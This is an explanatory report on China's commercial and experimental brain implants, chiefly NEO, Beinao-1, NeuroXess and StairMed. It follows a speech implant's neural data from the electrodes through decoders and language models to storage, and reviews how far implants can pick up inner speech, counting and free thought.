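# Neural data privacy and China's AI-powered brain implants

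## The implants, the data and the worries raised in 2026

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech. Electrodes pick up the small voltages that nerve cells produce, and software called a decoder maps those recordings to an intended action, such as closing a hand, moving a cursor or saying a word. The decoder's output, called decoded data, goes to a machine or a screen. One of the first BCIs, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*, came from the research consortium BrainGate in the early 2000s and let people with paralysis control a computer mouse and type on a virtual keyboard. Patients could get an implanted BCI only by joining a study until March 2026, when China approved one for sale.

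An implant is a BCI whose electrodes a surgeon places inside the skull, either in brain tissue or on the membranes over it. A headset reads the brain through the scalp. According to Liu Qiyu's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026), headsets require no surgery but give a weaker and less precise signal, while implants capture more detail but carry surgical risk and doubts about how long the hardware will last. At least several hundred thousand patients in China have used non-invasive BCIs, while roughly 120 people have lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026).

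A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict likely words. Connected to a BCI, it can help turn an uncertain brain signal into a readable sentence, or it can write on the user's behalf. *Symbiont w mozgu* (2025), from the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), describes the second use in the case of Bradford G. Smith, an implant user who relies on the chatbot Grok to draft his replies. When he cannot rely on Grok, he selects letters one at a time with a cursor. Other people on the same social network noticed that the drafted messages had better English and spelling than the average post. Smith does not use a Chinese device, but his case shows that some of the words under a user's name can come from the model. A chatbot also has to receive a conversation before it can suggest a reply.

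Neural data are recordings of brain activity, such as raw voltages, and anything computed from them, such as decoded text or commands. Mental privacy is a person's control over whether others can learn their thoughts, feelings or intentions from brain data. A device can put neural data at risk without much effect on mental privacy. For example, the theft of a file of hand-movement signals is a breach of medical data even if nobody can read the person's thoughts from it.

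### NEO, the implant on sale

The approved device is NEO, short for Neural Electronic Opportunity. A team led by Hong Bo at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed the system in 2023 and completed its first clinical trial, according to the university's *Do you know your thoughts can control technology?* The Shanghai company Neuracle Medical Technology makes the device. China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which approves medical devices for sale, registered NEO on March 13, 2026 in Class III, the highest-risk class.

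NEO's only function is to help people grasp objects when a spinal cord injury in the neck has left their hands unable to grip. Its coin-sized implant rests on the dura mater, the tough outer membrane around the brain, near the area that controls movement. When the user tries to close a hand, electrodes record the brain activity through the membrane and the implant transmits the signal wirelessly. A decoder identifies the intention to grasp, and an air-driven glove closes the fingers. Patients must be between 18 and 60 with a specific kind of spinal cord injury, according to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*, and Scientific American adds that they must still have some function in the upper arm.

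The evidence behind the approval comes from a trial of 32 patients, which Huashan Hospital in Shanghai led with 11 other institutions. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that every patient's grasp improved, but Huashan is Fudan's own hospital, so this is the trial leader's account of its own trial. Yicai Global reports a more informative later follow-up, from a conference talk by the hospital's president. After 12 months, 81.3 percent of participants had significantly better arm and hand function without any assistive device, which would be 26 people if the hospital followed up all 32. One patient, a 40-year-old man named Dong, trained for at least six hours a day. If the implant ran throughout, it recorded at least six hours of his brain activity a day, which gives some idea of how much neural data even a simple device can produce.

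Surgeons at Huashan performed the first commercial operation on July 13, 2026, the same day as the first prescription. Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) reports that a spinal cord injury in a car accident ten years earlier had left the patient with a weak grip, and that he had stopped improving with rehabilitation. The man, surnamed Xu, later told Yicai that he could pick up objects and pour water with the glove, but wanted lighter equipment and finer control of his fingers. By December 5, surgeons had performed 14 commercial implantations.

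The 14 commercial patients are few compared with the roughly 120 people who have lived with an implant for over a month. Even if all 14 are included in that group, more than a hundred people received their implants another way, in practice through clinical research. A trial consent form is therefore more likely than a product's terms to govern the data of most implant users in China today.

The reported totals for the different implants add up to more than 150, not 120. MIT Technology Review counts 36 trial uses of NEO since October 2023, 32 of them within a few months of 2025. The makers of two other implants report more than 44 implantations and 60 "clinical trials" respectively, and the 14 commercial operations make up the rest. Some of the difference must come from devices that surgeons have since removed, as they did with Dong's, and some probably comes from short tests. "Clinical trials"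 in company statements also seems to mean patients or procedures, not separate studies. The figure of 120 is a better estimate of how many people live with an implant, while the higher total is better for how many have ever had their brain activity recorded by one.

Further approvals may have followed NEO's. *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that China had approved "a slew" of BCI devices during the year. *Çin, Neuralink'e rakip beyin çiplerinde vites yükseltti* (Demirel, 2026) also reported new commercial approvals and named the company Tiankai Suishi. Neither report establishes that the additional products go inside the skull. BCI devices include headsets and rehabilitation equipment, so the number of approvals doesn't show how many implants are on the market.

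### The implants behind it

Three other Chinese implants are far enough along to matter to a prospective patient. The first is Beinao-1, from the company NeuCyber and the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing. CGTN (2026) reported on a live-streamed operation in April at Beijing Tiantan Hospital, in which surgeons placed the coin-sized device outside the dura mater while hundreds of experts watched. Liu cites the institute's October figures of more than 44 implantations, a longest use of over 20 months and 170,000 hours of safe operation in total, or about five months per patient. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026) gave a much lower count in July. Either the trial filled very quickly over the summer or the July figure was already out of date, and the October figure is safer to use. A successor, Beinao-2, was due to start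 clinical validation in the second half of 2026.

NeuroXess, a Shanghai company, places flexible electrodes under the dura, on the surface of the brain. Its system for restoring hand movement entered the regulator's fast-track review in July 2026, according to *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026). This review shortens the route to a decision, but entering it does not mean the system has been approved. The company says that one patient has used the implant to browse the internet, steer a wheelchair and make fine finger movements through a powered glove. It also plans a factory that can deliver tens of thousands of sets a year, though China has had only 14 commercial implantations so far.

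The third maker, StairMed, had its wireless implant in the same fast-track programme by November 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's BCI pioneers forge distinct paths to decode the brain* (2025). Its electrodes are a hundredth of the width of a human hair. The implant closely resembles one from a Shanghai centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids paralyzed patients* (2025) describes two patients with high-level paralysis who used the centre's implant to drive a wheelchair, send a robotic dog to fetch deliveries and drink from a cup held by a robotic arm. China Daily calls the maker "a corporate partner". StairMed is a likely candidate because it is in the same city and its electrodes are also unusually soft, but the table marks this link as an inference.

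| Implant | Electrode position | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle and Tsinghua University) | On the dura mater, outside the brain | Grasping with a glove after spinal cord injury in the neck | Approved March 13, 2026; 14 commercial implantations by December 5 |
| Beinao-1 (NeuCyber and the Chinese Institute for Brain Research) | On the dura mater, outside the brain | Movement after spinal cord injury or stroke | In trials; recruitment complete; application for registration planned for 2027 |
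| NeuroXess | Under the dura mater, on the brain's surface | Hand movement; speech decoding in a separate early trial | In trials; in fast-track review since July 2026 |
| StairMed | Probably in brain tissue (inferred) | Probably control of outside devices by paralysed people (inferred) | In fast-track review as of November 2025 |

Labels such as "invasive" and "semi-invasive" are a poor guide to electrode position. The Chinese Academy of Sciences calls Beinao-1 "semi-invasive", while the NMPA and most newspapers call NEO "invasive", although both devices sit on the same membrane, the dura. A Reuters report carried by The Standard said that an invasive BCI has electrodes "inserted directly into the brain", then correctly described NEO's implantation as extradural, which means outside the dura. The position and number of electrodes are a better guide than the label to how closely a device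 monitors the brain.

### Grasping a glove and decoding a sentence

Headlines in 2026 often conflated an approved implant that moves a hand with experimental implants that produce language. NEO, the approved implant, has eight sensors, all outside the dura, the membrane that covers the brain. Avinash Singh, a BCI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told MIT Technology Review that this "relatively less invasive" design may be one reason NEO won approval so quickly, ahead of the American company Neuralink, whose chip penetrates the brain. The design also limits what NEO can detect, because sensors outside the dura receive the blurred sum of signals from many nerve cells, which is enough to tell that a person wants to close a hand.

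Decoding language takes a richer signal. In January 2025, NeuroXess announced that it had decoded Chinese speech from one patient's brain in real time. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) reports that the company's trial patients had also used their minds to speak through a digital avatar and converse with an AI model. The device it describes has 256 channels, compared with NEO's eight sensors. People who worry about a machine that puts thoughts into words have this kind of system in mind, but it remains experimental. Although NeuroXess has the best-known Chinese speech result, it is first seeking approval, through fast-track review, for a hand-movement product that is much closer to what NEO does.

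There is no good evidence that NEO uses a language model. GMT8 Press' *The first invasive brain-machine interface medical device approved for market*, a translated notice of the approval, lists the implant, electrodes, signal transceiver, glove, surgical tools and three pieces of software, used for decoding, medical testing and clinical management. None of them is a language model. Huashan Hospital's account of the first commercial operation likewise describes software that decodes signals from outside the dura to identify an intended movement, which does not involve completing sentences. "AI-powered" may be a fair description, since a decoder can be a form of machine learning, but "LLM-powered" describes a different kind of product.

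That could change without any change to the implant, because a maker could connect the same hardware to new software. Fudan University says the Huashan team has started an alliance to share data from electrodes inside the skull, aiming to train its own AI model for brain science. Newswav's *China tests brain chip to control AI agents* links the Chinese Academy of Sciences implant to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Both are research projects, and neither shows that a product on sale contains a language model. But they give patients good reason to ask what the software does now and who can change it later.

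### What the coverage worried about

Fox News' *China approves world's first commercial brain chip*, published in June 2026, gave the most detailed list of worries in the popular press. It asked who owns the brain data, whether a company may sell or share them or use them to train AI, and whether an insurer, an employer or a government could demand access. It also asked what happens when a company changes its privacy policy after the implant has become part of a patient's daily life. Other questions concerned hacking, which threatens safety as well as privacy, because someone who can interfere with the commands between an implant and a wheelchair can injure the person sitting in it. The article called for clear limits on both companies and governments before the technology spreads beyond hospitals.

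Most of these questions already apply to NEO, which records neural data and sends them out of the body wirelessly, and whose use involves a company and a hospital. Ownership, resale, training and hacking matter even for a device that only opens and closes a glove. The worry about mental privacy depends much more on the device. Fox News itself noted that today's decoding may amount to whether a patient wants to move a cursor left or right, and placed the more sensitive data in the future. That is roughly accurate for NEO but understates the concern for the speech trials, which already aim to decode words.

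The article cited no case of actual harm, such as a leaked recording, a hacked implant or a patient whose employer had seen their data. Nor did the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI incident monitor collects news reports of harm from AI systems. Its entry on NEO, *China Approves World's First Commercial Brain-Computer Interface Implant*, classes the device as a hazard, the monitor's term for a case where harm has not occurred but plausibly could. The stated reason is that hackers might reach or manipulate neural data, which could injure the user or violate privacy and "cognitive autonomy". The entry is weak evidence that NEO is dangerous, because its text is labelled "AI generated", it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views, and it draws on press reports of the same kind as the Fox News article.

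The concern extends beyond China. A separate OECD entry from May, *AI-Enabled Brain-Computer Interfaces Advance, Raising Future Risks* (2026), likewise describes plausible risks to privacy and safety, but no harm so far, from Neuralink's implants and the wearable headsets of a start-up called Sabi. In China, Liu's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), published in July by the state-run China Economic Net, listed neural data privacy among the ethical issues that "will also require continued attention". On the Polish site Geekweek Interia, *Chiny wyprzedziły Neuralink. Pierwszy komercyjny implant w mózgu* (2026) presented the July operation chiefly as a lead over Neuralink, which was still waiting for American approval.

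The absence of reported harm is not very reassuring, because commercial use had lasted less than five months by early December and involved 14 operations. A doctor would probably notice an injury from a hijacked glove, but a patient whose recording was copied would feel no different and may never learn of it. Neuracle, which is best placed to describe its own safeguards, did not answer MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

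## Tracing the data from electrode to language model

A speech implant produces several kinds of neural data that differ in size, in how easily a stranger could read them, and in where copies are likely to end up. A consent form that mentions only "brain data" therefore leaves much unspecified.

This section follows the data of an invented patient, Lin. She is 55, lives in Shanghai and can no longer speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Her wireless implant rests on the surface of her brain and has 256 channels, each carrying the signal from one electrode. She uses it for six hours a day, mostly to talk to her family. Nobody sells such a device yet, but Chinese teams have tried each part of it in patients.

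### From the electrode to the decoder

The data start as small voltages at the electrodes, before there is any file to copy. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what happens next in a speech implant from NeuroXess. Surgeons laid a flexible sheet of 256 electrodes, spaced 3 mm apart, over the brain area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx and over neighbouring language areas.

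An amplifier strengthens the voltages and a digitiser converts them into numbers. The NeuroXess team recorded 15,000 samples a second from each electrode. These numbers are the raw signal, the first kind of neural data that can be stored. A microphone recorded the patient's voice at the same time, because training a decoder requires matching each sound to the brain activity that went with it. The training files for a speech implant can therefore include voice recordings and transcripts, and a privacy promise that covers only neural data may leave out the audio.

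The data then has to leave the body. The patient in the NeuroXess study did not have a wireless implant, but the company has since given one to a man with a spinal cord injury. Xu's *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* reports that its battery sits under the skin of the chest and that both power and data travel without a cable. Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) describes another implant, tested by Huashan Hospital and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that sends its signals to a receiver in a cap the patient wears.

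The capacity of the wireless link affects privacy because it limits whether an implant can send its raw signal. At 15,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, 256 channels produce about 61 megabits a second, which is a heavy load for a small battery-powered device. A decoder needs far less. The NeuroXess software keeps only the fast activity between 70 and 170 cycles a second and calculates its strength in each channel 100 times a second. These measurements, called features, come to about 0.4 megabits a second at 16 bits each. If the implant computes the features itself and sends only those, the raw signal never leaves the body. If it sends the raw signal, whoever runs the receiver can store it and analyse it later for other purposes. Xu does not say which the wireless NeuroXess device sends, so a patient would have to ask the maker.

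A computer beside Lin's bed runs the decoder. It follows the NeuroXess design, in which one program detects the start of a syllable and extracts one second of features, from 0.3 seconds before the start to 0.7 seconds after it. Two neural networks then process these features in parallel. One gives a probability for each of 394 syllables, and the other gives a probability for each of Mandarin's four tones.

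The trained decoder is also neural data, since the software computes it from Lin's recordings. Judging by the layer sizes that Qian and colleagues report, it would contain millions of adjustable values and fit in a file of tens of megabytes. Nobody could read that file as text, but someone who also had Lin's stored features could run the decoder on them and recover a large part of what she said, without access to the implant.

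### What NeuroXess achieved in Mandarin

The patient was a 43-year-old woman whom Huashan Hospital was treating for epilepsy. Her doctors were using the electrodes to locate the source of her seizures before surgery, and left them in for 13 days. She could speak, and over 11 days the team collected about nine hours of recordings while she read single characters aloud. She read 130 of the syllables at least 60 times each and the other 264 at least 30 times each.

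Using brain signals alone, the decoder identified syllables from a set of 394 with a median accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with about 0.25 percent by chance. It identified the tone correctly 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Accuracy rose from 20.4 percent with five repetitions of each syllable in the training data to 55.6 percent with 20. Developers therefore have a technical reason to record patients for many hours and keep the recordings.

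The test on whole sentences was much narrower. The patient read a fixed set of five sentences aloud six times. The system got 61.5 percent of characters right without a language model and 73.1 percent with one, at 49.7 characters a minute. These percentages are consistent with a set of 26 characters, which would mean the language model corrected about three. Qian and colleagues had also trained the language model on the sentences used in the experiment, so it would probably help less in free conversation. On the day of the test, the software used the microphone to detect when each syllable began, which would not work for someone who cannot speak. The study is good evidence that electrodes on the brain's surface can distinguish hundreds of Mandarin syllables, but weak evidence that a patient like Lin could hold a conversation.

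A trial announced in November 2026 came closer to that. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports on a woman with ALS, surnamed Li, who received two StairMed implants at Huashan Hospital in September. Their electrodes enter the brain tissue. One implant has 256 channels in an area that carries articulation signals, and the other has 256 in an area that carries tone signals. In a test that allowed any Chinese character, the team reported more than 95 percent accuracy at about 80 characters a minute when Li tried to speak aloud, and above 90 percent at about 110 characters a minute when she deliberately recited words in her head. The figures come from one patient, and the team has not yet published a paper.

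According to Inside BCI, NeuroXess said in May 2026 that another epilepsy patient had reached a faster speed, 300 characters a minute, but the company has not published that result either. The similar figure in Xu's article, 300 words a minute, is the company founder's forecast of what implants combined with AI models could eventually reach.

For privacy, the open vocabulary of Li's test matters more than its speed. Li's decoded text now includes what she wants to tell her family, whereas the NeuroXess patient read sentences that the researchers chose, so a leak of that patient's decoded text would reveal very little about her.

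Researchers have decoded some speech, as well as movement, from electrodes outside the dura. Inside BCI reports that a team implanted Beinao-1 in a 67-year-old woman with ALS in March 2025 and decoded a limited set of Chinese words with 52 percent accuracy.

### Correcting the decoder's guesses

"AI-powered" can refer to three uses of a large model with an implant. The most common in speech research is correcting the decoder's output. This is especially useful in Mandarin because so many words sound alike. Qian and colleagues count about 418 basic syllables, or 1,298 with tones, for some 3,500 common characters. More than 20 characters share the pronunciation *jiā*, including those for "family", "plus" and "good".

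The usual method combines two probabilities:

P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability that the user meant a certain text, given the recorded signal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The decoder supplies P(signal | text), which measures how well that text would explain the signal. The language model supplies P(text), which is how likely the text is before considering the signal. *A brain-to-text framework for decoding natural tonal sentences* (2024) describes a Mandarin system that combines syllables, tones and context in this Bayesian way.

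Suppose Lin tries to say *wǒ yào shuì*, "I want to sleep". Changing the tone of the last syllable gives *wǒ yào shuǐ*, "I want water". The following numbers are invented, and the last column assumes these are the only two candidates.

| Candidate | P(signal \| text) | P(text) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to sleep" | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 36% |
| "I want water" | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.0018 | 64% |

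The screen shows "I want water", although Lin meant "I want to sleep" and the signal fits that sentence better. The mistake is hard to spot because "I want water" is a normal sentence. When two characters have the same sound and tone, the decoder gives them the same score, and the choice depends entirely on the language model. Decoded text therefore partly reflects other people's writing, and anyone who treats it as an exact record of what Lin said will sometimes be wrong.

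A correction model can be small. NeuroXess used a 3-gram model, which stores statistics on runs of up to three characters and can easily run on a bedside computer. A larger model can use the whole sentence. In *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted an open LLM with 7 billion parameters, the values set during training. They worked with 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in the brain. For each sentence, they converted the decoder's output into the 20 most likely syllable sequences. The LLM picked the best three, then wrote a Chinese sentence from them.

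In the best patient's spoken sentences, 14.7 percent of characters were wrong. The average was 35.9 percent across the seven patients whose decoded syllables were good enough for the comparison. The small model still did better than the large commercial models the team tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and beat the best of them by about five percentage points on spoken sentences. Yuan and colleagues wanted a small model partly because hospitals usually cut their data storage off from outside networks, so the software has to run locally. The result suggests that a hospital can keep the correction step in-house without losing accuracy, though the test used only a few dozen sentences.

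The team does not explain how it ran the commercial models. If it used the providers' online services, syllables decoded from patients' brains left the hospital, but they came from sentences the researchers had written. The same arrangement would expose Lin's own conversation. It could also expose sentences she never meant to say, because a list of 20 candidates contains many wrong ones. A patient should ask whether the system stores these lists and for how long.

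Li's system in Shanghai uses a much larger model, a Chinese LLM with tens of billions of parameters that uses context to choose between characters that sound alike (江, 2026, *“我的生活有奔头了”，中国学者让渐冻症患者“说话”*). At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB and runs on a good desktop computer. A 50-billion-parameter model takes up about 100 GB and is more likely to run on a server, which could belong to the hospital, StairMed or an outside provider. Inside BCI notes that the team did not name the model, so the public cannot look up its maker's terms.

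### Training one model on many people's recordings

A large model can also learn from brain recordings themselves. INSIDE, a Shanghai start-up, worked with Huashan Hospital on what Xinhua calls a "ChatGPT-like model" for EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The comparison presumably refers to training one large model on a lot of data and then adapting it to particular tasks. The hospital's president, Mao Ying, expects the model to help with decoding language, interpreting images, analysing movement and controlling devices. The hospital's partner companies can also train models on a dataset shared between hospitals.

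Xinhua reports that the model recognised Mandarin phonemes with over 83 percent accuracy, but it is unclear whether the figure refers to phonemes or syllables. A phoneme is a single speech sound, and Mandarin has a few dozen. Xinhua puts the number at more than 400, which is roughly how many syllables Mandarin has. Picking one syllable out of 400 is much harder than picking one sound out of a few dozen. Xinhua also does not say how many patients the figure covers, and accuracy can vary widely between patients. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, which also involved Huashan Hospital, the decoder identified the opening consonant of a spoken Mandarin syllable 85 percent of the time in the best patient but only 60 percent on average. For the rest of the syllable, the figures were 80 and 50 percent.

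In that study, each patient had a separate decoder rather than a shared brain model, and the LLM was trained on public collections of Chinese sentences. The team lists pooling recordings from several patients as future work, and *NeuroSketch* (2025) describes both the decoder they used and plans for large-scale training. To pool recordings, Qian and colleagues explain, developers might match each patient's electrode positions to a standard brain map, train a model on everyone's data and then adjust it with a small amount of data from each new patient. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, have already trained a speech system that starts from recordings across several tasks and species.

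A shared model might save Lin many hours of training, but her raw signals or features would have to go to whoever trains it. That could be the hospital, the maker of her implant or a company she has never dealt with. If she later has her recordings deleted, the model will still contain what it learned from them unless the developer retrains it without her data.

### Talking to a chatbot through the implant

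The third use is conversation with a chatbot. The system sends the sentence Lin's implant produces to the chatbot as if she had typed it, and the model does not help to decode the signal. Qian and colleagues report that when the NeuroXess patient talked to an AI model this way, the system decoded 65.4 percent of characters correctly. A chatbot can often work out the meaning of a message with that many errors, but its reply may rest on something the user did not say.

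The chatbot is the use that routinely sends data to a third party, unless the hospital or the implant's maker runs it. The chatbot's provider gets no brain signals, but it receives Lin's decoded text and can build a history of her conversations. Correction sends data outside only if an outside company hosts the correction model. Training a shared model may also send recordings outside, but in batches, and Lin can keep speaking through her implant without taking part.

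The hospital could check where the correction model runs by disconnecting the bedside computer from the internet while Lin is speaking. If her sentences still appear and only the chatbot stops working, the model runs locally. The computer could still save the data and upload them once it is back online, so the hospital would also need to inspect the computer's network traffic.

Patients also use their implants with outside services other than chatbots. Another NeuroXess patient used hers to operate the messaging app WeChat and the shopping app Taobao, according to Xinhua. *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that one StairMed user makes phone calls through the logistics software of an e-commerce business. These services receive the same messages, orders and calls that they would get from any other customer, but the implant's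 own software can also record everything the user does in them.

### Output, storage and file sizes

Decoded text can leave the system in several forms. *国内首例汉语双靶点脑机接口临床试验成功* (李 and 王, 2026) reports that Li's text appears on a screen and is also spoken aloud in a copy of the voice she had before her illness. According to 江, her team has also built a phone app so that she can communicate with her family. Each of these outputs may create another copy of her words. The phone may keep a history of messages, and whoever runs the voice software has a model that can generate any sentence in her voice.

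Some storage is unavoidable. The NeuroXess decoder needed recordings from the first ten days to work on the eleventh, and developers may want fresh recordings to retrain it because brain signals can drift over time. How long the older recordings need to be kept may differ for each kind of data. The table gives the sizes for Lin, assuming 1,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample. The locations it lists are possibilities to ask about and do not describe any particular product.

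| Kind of data | Size | Where copies could be |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 1.8 GB an hour | Implant (briefly), bedside computer, hospital server, company cloud |
| Features | 184 MB an hour | Implant (briefly), bedside computer, hospital server, company cloud |
| Trained decoder | Tens of megabytes in total | Bedside computer, hospital server, company cloud |
| Decoded text | 9 kB an hour | Bedside computer, phone, hospital server, company cloud, outside model provider |

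An hour of raw signal takes up about 1.8 GB (256 channels × 1,000 samples a second × 2 bytes × 3,600 seconds). An hour of text at 50 characters a minute is 3,000 characters, or about 9 KB, since a Chinese character usually takes up three bytes. An implant with eight channels, like NEO, would produce about 58 MB of raw signal an hour at the same sampling rate, and no text.

Real recordings can be much larger. At the 15,000 samples a second that NeuroXess used, 256 channels produce nearly 28 GB an hour. Channel counts are also rising. Tsinghua University's *4096-Channel Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Electrode Array Developed by Xing Sheng’s Research Group* (2026) describes an array that would produce about 29 GB an hour even at 1,000 samples a second. Companies have some reason to delete raw signals because storing them is expensive, but text costs almost nothing to keep.

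The most readable data are also the easiest to copy. At six hours a day, Lin's raw signals would fill about 4 terabytes in a year, and a thief would need a decoder to turn them into words. Her decoded text for the same year would take up about 20 MB, small enough to email, and anyone who reads Chinese could understand it. Over a connection of 10 megabits a second, an hour of raw signal takes about 25 minutes to upload, while an hour of text takes less than a hundredth of a second. A hospital that looks for unusually large transfers might notice the theft of the raw signals but would almost certainly miss the theft of the text.

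## Judging what recordings reveal beyond what the user means to express

Apart from the decoder's mistakes, Lin's decoded text consists of sentences she tried to say. Her raw signals and features may contain more, because the electrodes keep recording while she listens to her family, reads, counts her pills or thinks about something she would rather keep to herself. If someone can extract this information, the implant threatens her mental privacy as well as the privacy of her conversations.

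Headlines about "mind reading" cover very different results. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a decoder that outputs text may have picked an answer from a list, transcribed exact words or reconstructed the gist. Picking one of five known stories is far easier than writing down an unknown one. It also matters whether the person was trying to communicate, since a speech implant is meant to transcribe what a patient tries to say.

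### Inner speech in motor cortex

Inner speech means words a person thinks without trying to say them aloud. The most thorough test of whether implants pick it up is in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025). The study involved four people in the American BrainGate2 trial who had lost intelligible speech to ALS or a stroke. One could move only his eyes. Each had 128 to 384 electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement.

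The team began with seven short English words. Participants tried to say each word, mimed it, imagined it in several ways, heard it and read it silently. For three of the four participants, the decoder could distinguish the words better than chance (14.3 percent) in every condition, using electrodes in one small area low on the motor strip. It correctly identified 72.6 percent of the words one woman imagined, compared with 97.9 percent of those she tried to say. For another woman, it correctly identified 92.1 percent of the words she only heard, which was better than for words she tried to say. A speech implant may therefore record something about what visitors say to the user, though they have not signed a consent form. The study did not attempt to transcribe a conversation, which is much harder than telling seven words apart.

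Imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity as spoken ones, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined sentences better than chance in all three people in that test. A company can therefore build a device that partly decodes inner speech without intending to.

Three participants then used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence, was 14, 24 and 33 percent. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it ranged from 26 to 54 percent. Many sentences would be understandable at the low end of that range but not at the high end. The large-vocabulary sessions were short, with 15 to 29 sentences each, and the participants silently repeated sentences from a screen. Li, the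 Shanghai patient with two StairMed implants, has since done better. Like the other participants, she recited words in her head deliberately, and over 90 percent of the characters were correct.

### Counting, remembering and free thought

To test whether electrodes pick up words that participants were not asked to produce, Kunz and colleagues gave them tasks that people often solve by talking to themselves. One woman saw three arrows, remembered them and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the researchers could decode the direction of each arrow from electrodes in her speech area more accurately than chance. The effect disappeared when she had to remember only one arrow, or a line drawing that she could remember as a picture. It grew when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words. The electrodes had apparently picked up something like a silent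 "up, right, up" rather than the planned hand movement. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only after she had begun to respond.

In another task, two participants silently counted shapes of one kind, of which there were between 10 and 20 in a grid of 100. When the researchers restricted the decoder's output to the numbers from one to twenty, the decoded numbers rose as the count went on, by 0.48 per decoded word for one participant and 0.33 for the other. A perfect transcript would rise by 1. With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, the output contained an average of only 0.45 number words per count for one participant and 2.0 for the other.

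The leak was therefore small, and it was much clearer when the researchers used what they knew about the task. An outsider may have similar knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a user is silently rehearsing a door code could also restrict the output to digits. Kunz and colleagues did not test this, and their results suggest that recovering a whole code would be difficult.

The researchers also asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. Most of the decoded text was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The team published none of this text, partly because they could not tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts and partly to protect the participants' mental privacy. They concluded that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

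One obstacle to decoding spontaneous thought is the training data. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, explain that a decoder would need recordings labelled with what the person was thinking at each moment, and only a decoder that already worked could supply those labels. Their argument is about electrodes on the scalp, but it also applies to implants, because better electrodes would not provide the labels. Developers can partly get around this by training a decoder on labelled recordings of attempted speech and applying it to inner speech, since spoken and imagined words overlap. This should work best for thoughts that already take the form of words, such as a rehearsed sentence, and worst for images or vague feelings.

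### Silencing inner speech and locking the decoder

Although the patterns for individual words are similar, attempted and inner speech differ in the average activity across all words. Kunz and colleagues call this difference the motor-intent dimension and define it as a direction:

v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

Each *c* is the average set of measurements across all seven words, and the denominator scales the result to length one. A recording's position along *v* indicates whether the person is trying to speak. When the researchers removed this direction from the data, a simple decoder still recognised the words about as well but more often confused saying a word with imagining it. The difference appeared even in the man who could move only his eyes.

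One safeguard uses this difference. The researchers trained a decoder on attempted sentences labelled with their speech sounds and on inner sentences labelled as silence. The decoder then produced little output during inner speech and remained about as accurate for attempted speech. The team tested this only on stored recordings, with 30 sentences per person and a 50-word vocabulary. Participants had imagined the inner sentences on instruction, so the test does not show whether the training would suppress counting or a half-formed thought.

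That safeguard would not work for a BCI that decodes inner speech, because it would silence the user. The team instead tried an unlocking phrase, "chittychittybangbang", which one participant said in her head before a sentence she wanted to send. In 80 real-time trials, half of them with the phrase, the system correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 (98.75 percent). It was far less reliable at decoding the sentences that got through, with a word error rate of 43 percent. With so few trials, the true rate of locking and unlocking failures could be as high as about 7 percent, which would be high for someone who thinks in words all day. The test also treated each sentence separately, but in a long conversation the user would need a reliable way to lock the system again.

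Both safeguards control the decoder's output but don't change the recording. Even while locked, the software has to process inner speech to detect the phrase. If the computer stores the neural features it processes, someone could later run them through a decoder that lacks the safeguard. A software update could also replace a decoder that ignores inner speech with one that decodes it.

Before a patient goes home, a hospital can test whether the decoder produces text the patient didn't mean to express. With the decoder running, the patient can silently count to twenty, read a page and listen to a visitor while staff watch for text on the screen. Staff should also check whether the computer saves neural features while the system is locked. A device like Li's, which accepts inner speech, needs some kind of lock, and her doctors should be able to explain how she locks it.

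### Decoding meaning from brain scans

The implants above decode the sounds or movements of speech. Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin have tried to decode meaning, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a brain scan that tracks blood flow. In their 2023 study, three people listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023).

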